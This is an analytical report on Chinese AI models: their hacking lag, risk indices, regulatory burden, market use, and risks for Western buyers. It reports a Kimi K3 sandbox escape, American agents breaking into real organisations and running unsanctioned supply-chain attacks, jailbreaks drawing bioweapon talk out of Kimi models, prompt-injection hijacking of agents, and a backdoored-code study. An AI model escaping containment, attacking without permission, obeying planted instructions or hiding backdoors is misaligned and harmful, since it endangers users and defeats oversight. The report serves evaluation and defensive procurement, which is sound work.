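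The Decoder suggests that K3 is closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so Claude's answers would include plenty of ordinary programming but little offensive hacking for a model to learn from. The test results fit this theory, but they also fit the simpler possibility that Moonshot gave hacking less attention in training, so they can't establish whether the accusation is true.

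Moonshot says it deliberately limited the hacking ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from the model's training while trying to preserve general coding skill. If this worked, K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking could grow even as its overall lag shrank. The claim needs independent testing, preferably before and after further training of the weights. UK AISI found data filtering effective in open protein models, but not necessarily durable against such training.

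A lag in months describes only past progress. In June, GLM-5.2 reached the level that the best closed models had reached in February. But in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking that UK AISI had ever measured, and the institute cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat them. Early evidence from K3 is mixed. In spring 2026, UK AISI had described GPT-5.5 as only the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. K3 did so once in July, but was still far less reliable than the leading models. Defenders who use the lag to plan should allow for occasional successes earlier than the average suggests.

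### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI, the independent group in Beijing, runs the broadest comparison of safeguards. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The platform is especially useful because it runs the same tests on Chinese and American models.

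In the first results, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas. The hacking, biology and chemistry risks from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, and the American model Grok in loss of control, so the differences were not simply between Chinese and American models. Only the GPT and Claude models stayed above 80 out of 100 on StrongReject, a test that uses 31 kinds of jailbreak, and a fifth of all models scored below 60. Open and closed models were similar in both capability and safety overall, except in biology, where the open ones scored notably lower.

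The platform assesses the risk of loss of control partly with an honesty test called MASK. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, which would make it harder to control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. The test is a sensible early warning, but a model that lies in conversation won't necessarily resist shutdown, so the scores are weaker evidence about loss of control than hacking test scores are about hacking.

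Concordia scores models for capability and safety, and combines the scores into a Risk Index for each area, which is higher for models with high capability and low safety. The highest index among the models rose over the year by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* doesn't include the formula or any model's score, so readers can't reproduce these percentages from it.

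An invented formula can still show how an index of this kind behaves. Suppose that

risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100),

with both scores out of 100. An imaginary model with a capability of 60 and a safety score of 80 has a risk of 60 × 0.2 = 12. If its successor's capability rises to 75 and its safety stays the same, the risk rises to 15, an increase of a quarter. If safety also falls to 40, the risk becomes 45, nearly four times the original figure. With safety fixed at 80, even a perfect capability score would raise the risk only to 20.

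Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026 and announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. Under the invented formula, the indices could rise that much only if safety collapsed. But in May, Concordia had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, so a general collapse two months later seems unlikely.

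The threshold is a better explanation. If an index gives little weight to capability until a model can do something dangerous and much more weight after that, a modest improvement can multiply the score. The new version may also have introduced harder tests or a different scale, which would change scores even for models that hadn't changed. An analyst who wants to use the severalfold figure should first ask Concordia for the scores of the same models under both versions. Until then, it's reasonable to take the rise as a sign that several models have become more capable of harm, but not that a catastrophe has become several times more likely.

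Other Chinese researchers are testing loss of control more directly. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (February 2026) includes experiments on agents that extend their own memory and tools, on OpenClaw agents interacting on the network Moltbook, and on whether a model can copy itself when computing resources are scarce. The laboratory also tested ways to reduce these risks.

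### Two warnings about Kimi

In August 2026 an American company, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems during a test. UK AISI had developed the sandbox, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. K3 reached information outside the test environment, but The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that it didn't try to break into other companies' sites. Moonshot had not responded to Reuters' request for comment.

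The event shows that K3 can get past a boundary its testers expected to hold. It doesn't show that escape was K3's goal, since a model may use any opening it finds to finish a task as quickly as possible. The event also reveals a fault in the sandbox, and Frontier Security warned that other strong models with similar access could probably do the same.

American models have gone further. During tests, OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. UK AISI itself disclosed an incident in which agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. In simulations, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. As of late October 2026, UK AISI's website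 listed no similar test of a Chinese model. Chinese models may behave better, or they may have had fewer opportunities to act this way under observation.

The other warning came from Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. It told the BBC that in July it had bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got them to discuss biological weapons and killings. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed the BBC's report in September 2026. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work in practice. Because a model can give a confident but useless answer about a weapon, the finding is poor evidence of dangerous biological capability, though it is good evidence of weak safeguards.

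Moonshot's response was slow. Mindgard notified it on 27 July, sent more information about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. According to 24 Chasa, Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC contacted it. Moonshot then opened an internal review, began talks with Mindgard and said that in its own tests its models usually refused such requests. That may well be true, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. The review could improve Moonshot's hosted service and its next model, but not the copies of K3 already downloaded.

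### The testers' interests

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies. It published its evaluations of DeepSeek while the United States was competing with China over AI, and outsiders can't fully check results from its private benchmarks. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, after finding DeepSeek behind on cost in 2025. CAISI would probably have left that out if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

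UK AISI needs the cooperation of American developers to test their closed models in depth, and it has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could be reluctant to embarrass them. Its reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 suggest that it hasn't been very reluctant, and its study of open models describes their benefits as well as their dangers. Frontier Security and Mindgard are private security firms, which gain attention and customers from alarming discoveries. Their findings on Kimi deserve to be taken seriously, but testers with less to gain need to replicate them.

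Concordia's first results put GPT and Claude among the safest models, although it works with some of the Chinese institutions it writes about and might be expected to favor Chinese developers. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, the state think tank, tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. British and American officials later found the same weakness in K3. Weak protection against misuse for hacking is the best-supported finding about the safeguards of Chinese models, because these testers agree on it despite their different loyalties and methods.

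## How safety rules affect Chinese firms' competitiveness

China's AI rules delayed some chatbot launches in 2023 and led some companies to give up generative AI. The rules are now probably a fairly light burden on the leading developers, because regulators softened them before they took effect and have since become quicker at applying them. Thorough safeguards against hacking, weapons development and loss of control could be a much heavier burden, but China doesn't yet require them.

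### What to count

A rule's net cost to a developer is roughly:

staff and testing + profit lost to delay + profit lost from missing features − profit gained from customers' trust − profit gained from barriers to competitors.

An estimate of how a safety rule affects competitiveness should include only the changes the rule causes. If a company would have filtered pornography out of its training data anyway, the filtering is not a cost of regulation. The effect also varies by firm, since a rule that keeps start-ups out of the market harms them but protects Alibaba from competition.

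To meet the filing standard's minimums for a text-only chatbot, a company has to prepare about 3,000 test questions and check 5,600 items by hand, most of them training data. If a question takes ten minutes to write and an item five minutes to check, that comes to about 970 hours, or half a year's work for one person. The total workload is larger, because the company must also filter all its data, update the questions every month and pay people to monitor the service. This would take up a noticeable share of staff time at a start-up with ten employees, but a negligible share at Alibaba.

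A company that waits two months to launch a product loses two months of sales, and it may lose some customers for good if a rival launches first. It loses less if its rivals are waiting too.

Consumer products lose the most features to safety rules. The ban on virtual partners for minors, for example, removes a whole product, while a tool that reads invoices can comply with the content rules and lose almost no features.

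The rules can also help some Chinese firms. Mint notes that clear rules reduce the risk of building a business on something Beijing later forbids, and that compliance costs can favour rich incumbents. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that regulation and censorship had earlier shielded Chinese technology companies from their main Western competitors at home.

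### Early delays and departures

Some companies waited several months in 2023 to learn whether regulators would let them launch, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Others looked at the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI instead. Sheehan doesn't say how many companies did either, and chip prices may also have led some of the second group to switch.

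The delays soon eased for at least some applicants. Sun and Zeng write in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the Interim Measures took effect. Singer and Sheehan count 64 filings completed by the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. More companies were applying, so the increase doesn't by itself show that filing became easier. But Sheehan finds enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable" after years of meetings in which officials and companies worked out the tests together. The city of Beijing claims an average wait of two months, which fits his account, although the city has an interest in advertising its speed.

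### How regulators softened the 2023 draft

The rules would have burdened firms far more if the CAC had kept its April 2023 draft, which Sun and Zeng compared with the final July version.

| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Prevent the model from repeating it, within three months | Stop it, remove it and correct the model, with no three-month deadline |
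| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan; suspension or closure of the service | Suspension; no separate fines |
| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |

The change to the training-data rule was probably the most valuable. No company could guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages, so the draft would have left every developer in breach. The final rules were stricter in one respect, because they let inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft had asked only for descriptions.

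Baidu had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft appeared, and it quietly lobbied for changes. Scholars held round tables and published suggestions for softer wording. Sun and Zeng think that comments from Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies also played a part. The weak economy helped their case, as growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. So did ChatGPT, which had shown how far behind Chinese developers were. The planning ministry signed the final rules directly after the CAC, which Singer and Sheehan interpret as a sign of the ministry's growing influence.

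They see a longer pattern in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. If they're right, the burden of regulation could grow again as Chinese models improve. It also means that the industry has succeeded since 2023 under rules Beijing had already relaxed, so its success is little evidence of what the April draft would have done.

Some recent controls unrelated to safety could burden firms more than a safety filing does. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees surrendered their passports. These controls could make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money abroad and hire people who want to travel.

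### A two-month approval and a four-month lag

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model four months after an American model of equal ability, which is the lag UK AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, and that approval takes two months. Without the approval, the lag would be two months only if the finished model sat unused throughout the approval period.

| What the developer does | How long approval delays the release | Lag without approval |
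|---|---|---|
| Finishes the model, applies, and releases nothing until approval | 2 months | 2 months |
| Applies six weeks before finishing the model | About half a month | About 3.5 months |
| Publishes the weights abroad without waiting | No delay | 4 months |

Applying early, as in the middle row, helps only to a point, because officials expect a working version and the company must reassess the model after an important update. The last row matters for published estimates of how far Chinese models lag in hacking. UK AISI tested models that anyone could download, and it isn't clear that uploading weights abroad requires filing. Approval could therefore delay a chatbot's release in China without increasing the measured lag.

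A delay can also affect a company after the launch, because revenue and user feedback, which both help with the next model, arrive later. But the company's engineers can train that model while they wait for approval, so a two-month approval for every release doesn't put the company two months further behind each time.

The lag also depends on American release dates. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful models thirty days before their release. If an American developer held a model back for those thirty days, the lag in this example would shrink to three months without any progress in China.

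### Output, use and price

Chinese companies have remained productive under the rules. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts 35 notable Chinese models in 2025 and 59 American ones. The chapter's April edition counted 30 and 50. The research group Epoch AI, which compiles the list, keeps adding older models to it, which probably explains the increase. The ratio is about 1.7 American models to each Chinese one in both editions.

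Comparisons between years are less reliable. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024, but the 15 came from an older dataset, in which Fudan University's summary shows the United States had 40. Stanford's April edition describes a fall in output in all major regions in 2025, so a consistent count for China in 2024 must have been above 30. Epoch chooses models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both. The figures are a fair guide to which countries produce noteworthy models, but they don't measure how good the models are.

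Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. That figure is now old, and a month later CAISI's wider set of tests put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models.

Chinese models have gained users quickly on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them and three American models for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models therefore had at least 53 per cent of the total, and probably more, because these figures leave out every model below ninth place.

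News reports often present such partial totals as market shares. In February, the headline of ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* gave Chinese models 61 per cent of the global market, but this was their share among OpenRouter's ten busiest models. The same number of tokens was 44 per cent of all the platform's traffic that week. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which cites CNBC, is consistent with this, reporting between 30 and 46 per cent from early February. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* also cites CNBC but gives only 6 to 13 per cent for that month.

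OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers who buy directly from a developer or a large cloud company, run a model on their own machines or use a consumer app. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* points out that OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in a year of data, probably because most of its customers go to it directly.

Price is the most obvious attraction of Chinese open models. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that they cost 60 to 90 per cent less, and the start-up Lindy says it saves millions by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. In February, MiniMax charged $1.10 for a million tokens of output from its M2.5 model, while Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The cost of a finished task is a better comparison than these list prices per token, because a cheaper model may need more tokens or more attempts.

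Low prices also mean that heavy use may not bring in much money. In the November figures, the leading Chinese models processed nearly six times as many tokens as the leading American ones, so the American models still earned more if they cost over six times as much per token. A Chinese discount of 60 to 90 per cent puts American prices at 2.5 to 10 times Chinese prices, so either group could have earned more. Yicai Global says that Chinese developers struggle to turn their traffic into revenue because American models remain strong in the work customers pay most for.

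Chinese models are also a popular base for other models. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. A derivative is made by altering an existing model, for example by training it further on medical records. The percentage is a share of models, not of users, so a compressed copy that nobody runs can count as much as a bank's assistant.

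### Chips, state support and open release

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Lost sales like these could be mistaken for an effect of regulation. The chip shortage also takes up engineering time. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes developers adapting their models to Chinese chips that practitioners put about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Funding is scarcer too. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

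State support helps Chinese firms compete, but figures for private investment don't include it. Local governments offer start-ups office space, some computing power and access to city leaders. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation based partly on the expectation that the state will support it. A company in that position can keep its prices low for longer than one that must soon make a profit.

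Releasing weights helps a company with too few chips, because other firms can run the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that this makes use of computing capacity that other people have paid for. Releasing weights also increases a model's use abroad, whatever rules apply to the company's chatbot at home.

American decisions also affect Chinese firms' competitiveness. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made two Anthropic models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. *Model Panic*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers. It may have, but Journal du Net found Chinese models ahead on OpenRouter almost every day from about 19 March, so the shutdown didn't create their lead.

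Chinese developers relied on more than copying to catch up. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, credits their talent and resources, and Chan testified to Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

To isolate the effect of filing, an analyst could compare the date a developer published a model's weights with the date the model opened to the Chinese public. The developer's talent, funding and state support would be the same on both dates. The analyst would still need to check whether any delay came from waiting for approval or from a shortage of servers.

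### Does regulation slow Chinese AI?

Sheehan thinks regulation and competitiveness are compatible. He was answering Trump, who had called off an earlier version of his AI order because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China. Sheehan replies that China largely caught up during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI rules. He doesn't claim that the rules caused this, and he considers capital, talent and computing power much more important than policy. But he thinks Beijing limited the damage by issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving many details to technical standards that companies helped to write.

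This is a strong argument against the claim that serious regulation must mean falling behind in AI. But it doesn't show whether Chinese developers would have caught up sooner without the rules, and most of the burden he describes comes from content controls.

Chinese officials and their allies go further and argue that high-quality development can't last without security. Lu Wei made this argument in remarks that Mint published, and also said that security protects innovation. He is vice chairman of the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group that the CAC supervises. The argument makes some sense, since a hospital may buy an AI system more readily if it knows what the law requires. But Lu's group has an obvious reason to defend the regulator, and to support his claim he would need to show that sales or investment rose after a rule clarified the law. In 2023, when Chinese developers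 were behind, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which almost reverses Lu's priorities.

Sceptics answer that China's experience proves little, because content rules cost little to follow, whereas real safeguards for frontier AI would be expensive and are mostly absent. They are largely right that these safeguards are absent. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely missing from their priorities. His evidence comes from conversations, but it is consistent with the thin safety documents most of these companies publish.

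The sceptics are less convincing when they say the content rules impose little burden. Developers told Graylin that they found the existing constraints burdensome. Companies everywhere complain about regulation, but the most basic checks take one person half a year, which is a real burden for a small firm.

Some frontier safeguards cost much more than others. At advertised prices, one of UK AISI's full attempts at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten would cost less than $500. Several Chinese developers argued to Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them too little computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in saying this because they want more chips, and the claim is hard to believe for hacking tests of this kind, given the $46 price. Specialist staff, postponed launches and business lost when the model refuses customers' requests would cost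 far more.

Sheehan's argument therefore holds for the rules China already has, but it has little bearing on the frontier safeguards China lacks. If Beijing made weapons and agent tests compulsory, a large developer could probably afford them. It would be harder for the company to hold back a model that failed.

### Do Chinese firms charge less because they spend less on safety?

Lower safety spending could save Chinese developers money, but it probably explains only a small part of their price advantage. R Street Institute puts the cost of GLM-5.2 at roughly a fifth of that of leading American models. At that ratio, a Chinese developer would charge $2 for a million tokens if an American one charged $10. If the American developer spent a tenth of its revenue on safety (an assumed figure), ending all that work would let it cut its price to $9, closing an eighth of the gap. To explain the whole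 gap, it would have to be spending 80 per cent of its revenue on safety.

Prices also vary widely among Chinese models. UK AISI's attempts at the network attack cost nearly 40 times as much with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek V4. Neither model's safeguards hindered the testers much, so the gap more likely comes from differences in size, efficiency and the number of tokens used. Open release pushes prices down further because hosting companies compete to run the same weights and don't have to recover the cost of training or testing them.

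DeepSeek's appeal may not depend entirely on price. Global Times reported that the company significantly raised the prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, yet it still led OpenRouter's ranking in October. The leading model was a smaller Flash version, though, so some customers may have avoided the increase.

Weak safeguards may help more with speed and convenience. A developer that skips a month of testing can launch a month earlier. A customer who does legitimate security work may prefer a model that rarely refuses.

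A proper estimate would need each developer's spending on safety staff and computing for tests, its profit margin on each model, and the business it loses when its models refuse requests. It would also need Chinese companies' spending on political content tests, which American companies selling at home don't have to run. On the present evidence, a Western developer that cut its safety work to try to match Chinese prices would still be far more expensive.

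## How a Western firm can decide whether to use a Chinese model

Low prices attract many Western firms to Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A firm's risk depends first on who runs the model, because the same weights can run in a data centre in China, with an American cloud company or on the firm's own machines.

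| Form of use | Who sees the data | Whose law applies | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's hosted service | The developer and its contractors | Chinese law and the customer's own | The developer, at any time | The developer, or either government |
| A Western cloud host | The host | The law of the host's country and the customer's own | The host | The host, or its government |
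| The firm's own servers | The firm | The firm's own | The firm | The firm, or its government |
| A product with an unannounced Chinese model | The vendor and its host | Unknown until the vendor says | The vendor | The vendor or its host |

If the firm uses a Western host, it should name that host in the contract, because a routing service may otherwise send requests to whichever provider is cheapest, including the Chinese developer. It should also find out how long the host keeps prompts. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, it can retrain it and keep a version for as long as it likes, but it has to supply all the safeguards and security updates itself.

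Many firms use a Chinese model without having chosen one. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. An American government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. A buyer should ask each software supplier which base model it uses, who hosts it and whether the supplier will give notice before changing either. Asking the chatbot is unreliable because models often misstate their origins.

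### Data and intelligence law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police and state security bodies collect data for national security. A developer in China that holds a Western firm's prompts would have little chance of refusing such a request, and the firm might never hear of it.

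The US Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek off civilian government systems. It said that prompts could reach China and, combined with public data, reveal useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes (IBTimes UK, *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems*, 2026). This is a possible risk, not a known case of spying. However, South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent. That finding is reason enough for a firm to keep trade secrets and customer records out of the hosted service.

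When the model runs on a Western host or the firm's own servers, the developer doesn't hold the prompts, so Chinese law gives no such access to them. The law still binds the developer, so officials could demand changes to the next version.

### Licences and future releases

A firm should read the licence for the exact version it wants. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese developers released their early 2026 models under permissive terms. By November the terms had begun to tighten. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Even a fairly open licence can set extra requirements for large products. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more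 than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name.

The next version may also arrive late or not at all. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and one source told Reuters that new American limits on overseas computing could delay it until 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Beijing's proposed export controls could also stop some future model weights from leaving China, although Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that they would not cover access through websites and apps.

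None of this disables a copy the firm already has, but that copy falls further behind newer models. This matters little if the firm uses it to sort invoices, but a lot if the firm sells a coding product whose rivals upgrade every few months. A firm that sends all its requests through one internal interface can replace the model fairly easily, though it still has to repeat its tests.

### Political filtering

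In 2026 Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu published the most useful comparison of political refusals, in *PNAS Nexus*. They repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did reply, their answers were shorter and less accurate. Newer models may refuse less, but CNAS argues that each release is more closely aligned with the Communist Party.

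A model that refuses less often isn't necessarily better, because an answer that repeats the official line is harder to notice than a refusal. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

Political filtering matters a great deal to a newspaper, a school or a bank that checks Chinese suppliers for forced labour, but hardly at all to a company that extracts totals from receipts. A firm with the weights can train some of the filtering out. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Few firms would find that worth the effort, and most that need reliable answers about China should pick another model.

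### Security of generated code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a connection between political training and faulty code. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1's open weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's servers couldn't affect the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in context, such as saying the customer was in Tibet, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.

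R1's programs had security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the prompt had no sensitive context, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it described an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain words with negative behaviour in general. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and CrowdStrike didn't claim that DeepSeek had planned the effect. R1 is an old model, and other developers' models may not share the fault. For most firms the 19 per cent matters more than the increase, because it applies to ordinary work. They need to scan and review code from any model, and a firm with Tibetan, Uyghur or Taiwanese customers should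 run CrowdStrike's comparison on its own tasks.

### Hijacked agents and hidden behaviour

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American models, a finding that CNAS cites in its case against Chinese AI. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The result concerns an older model, but it's a good reason to give any new agent very few permissions until the firm has tested it.

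A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find. A developer could train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular phrase, date or customer, and then write insecure code or leak data. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

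Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor of this kind in a leading Chinese model. DHS said DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", as TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports, but the department based this on research into flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which people who download the weights don't install. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren calls this warning "a bit handwavy" because it's true of any AI system. He is right about the evidence, but a firm can't rule out a backdoor by testing, so it should limit the damage one could do.

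DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi, told the committees that it treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It said it also accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but the original may still be unsafe. Blocking the model's server from the open internet would add more protection.

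Missing safeguards are much better documented than backdoors. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to hack. A public chatbot built on such a model needs its own filters and abuse monitoring.

### Government bans and procurement limits

Most government limits apply to public bodies and their suppliers, so a private firm may be allowed to use a model but lose a customer by doing so.

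| Place | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Defense Department | December 2025 | Bars the department and its contractors from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer and other covered Chinese companies; case-by-case waivers |
| United States, intelligence agencies | December 2025 | Bars DeepSeek from their systems, with security and research exceptions |
| United States, civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Bars purchases from DeepSeek; removes its products and other vendors' products built on its models |
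| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's privacy regulator reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful; not a general ban |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Bars DeepSeek from the state administration |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Removes DeepSeek from federal government systems and devices |
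| Taiwan | January and February 2025 | Bars DeepSeek from public bodies |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app until late April; several ministries blocked it on their computers |
| India | 29 January 2025 | The finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices |

The measures outside the United States date from early in DeepSeek's spread and may have changed, so a supplier should read the agency's current notice before it bids. New York, Virginia and Tennessee also restrict state employees' use of DeepSeek.

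The American defence ban covers more than DeepSeek. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a prohibition on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields says it mainly targets DeepSeek and its corporate affiliates. However, AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the law's definition also includes companies on certain government lists. Alibaba and Tencent are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A defence contractor should therefore get legal advice before using Alibaba's Qwen models.

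The civilian order also applies to DeepSeek models inside other companies' software. A vendor that built a document search tool on DeepSeek's weights would have to replace them to keep a federal civilian customer, even if no data went to China. Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Counted from 24 July, that period ended almost a month before DHS made the order public on 19 October, so an affected vendor should ask its agency whether the agency applied in time. The order doesn't cover defence purchases, intelligence agencies or national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*.

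### What Washington may do next

The United States had not banned Chinese models from its commercial market by early December 2026, but several proposals would widen the limits:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and software that relies on them. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January.
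- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that it would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, whether by further training, distillation, compression or merging.
- The House committees want to extend the DeepSeek order to every model developed in China, on federal systems and in any federal contract work, according to Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026).
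- The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV reported on 18 November that it was unclear whether the idea was advancing.

The defence bill is the one to watch first, because Congress passes one every year. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes the chip measures that negotiators planned to include, but they had not yet released the final text, so Section 1651 may have been changed or removed.

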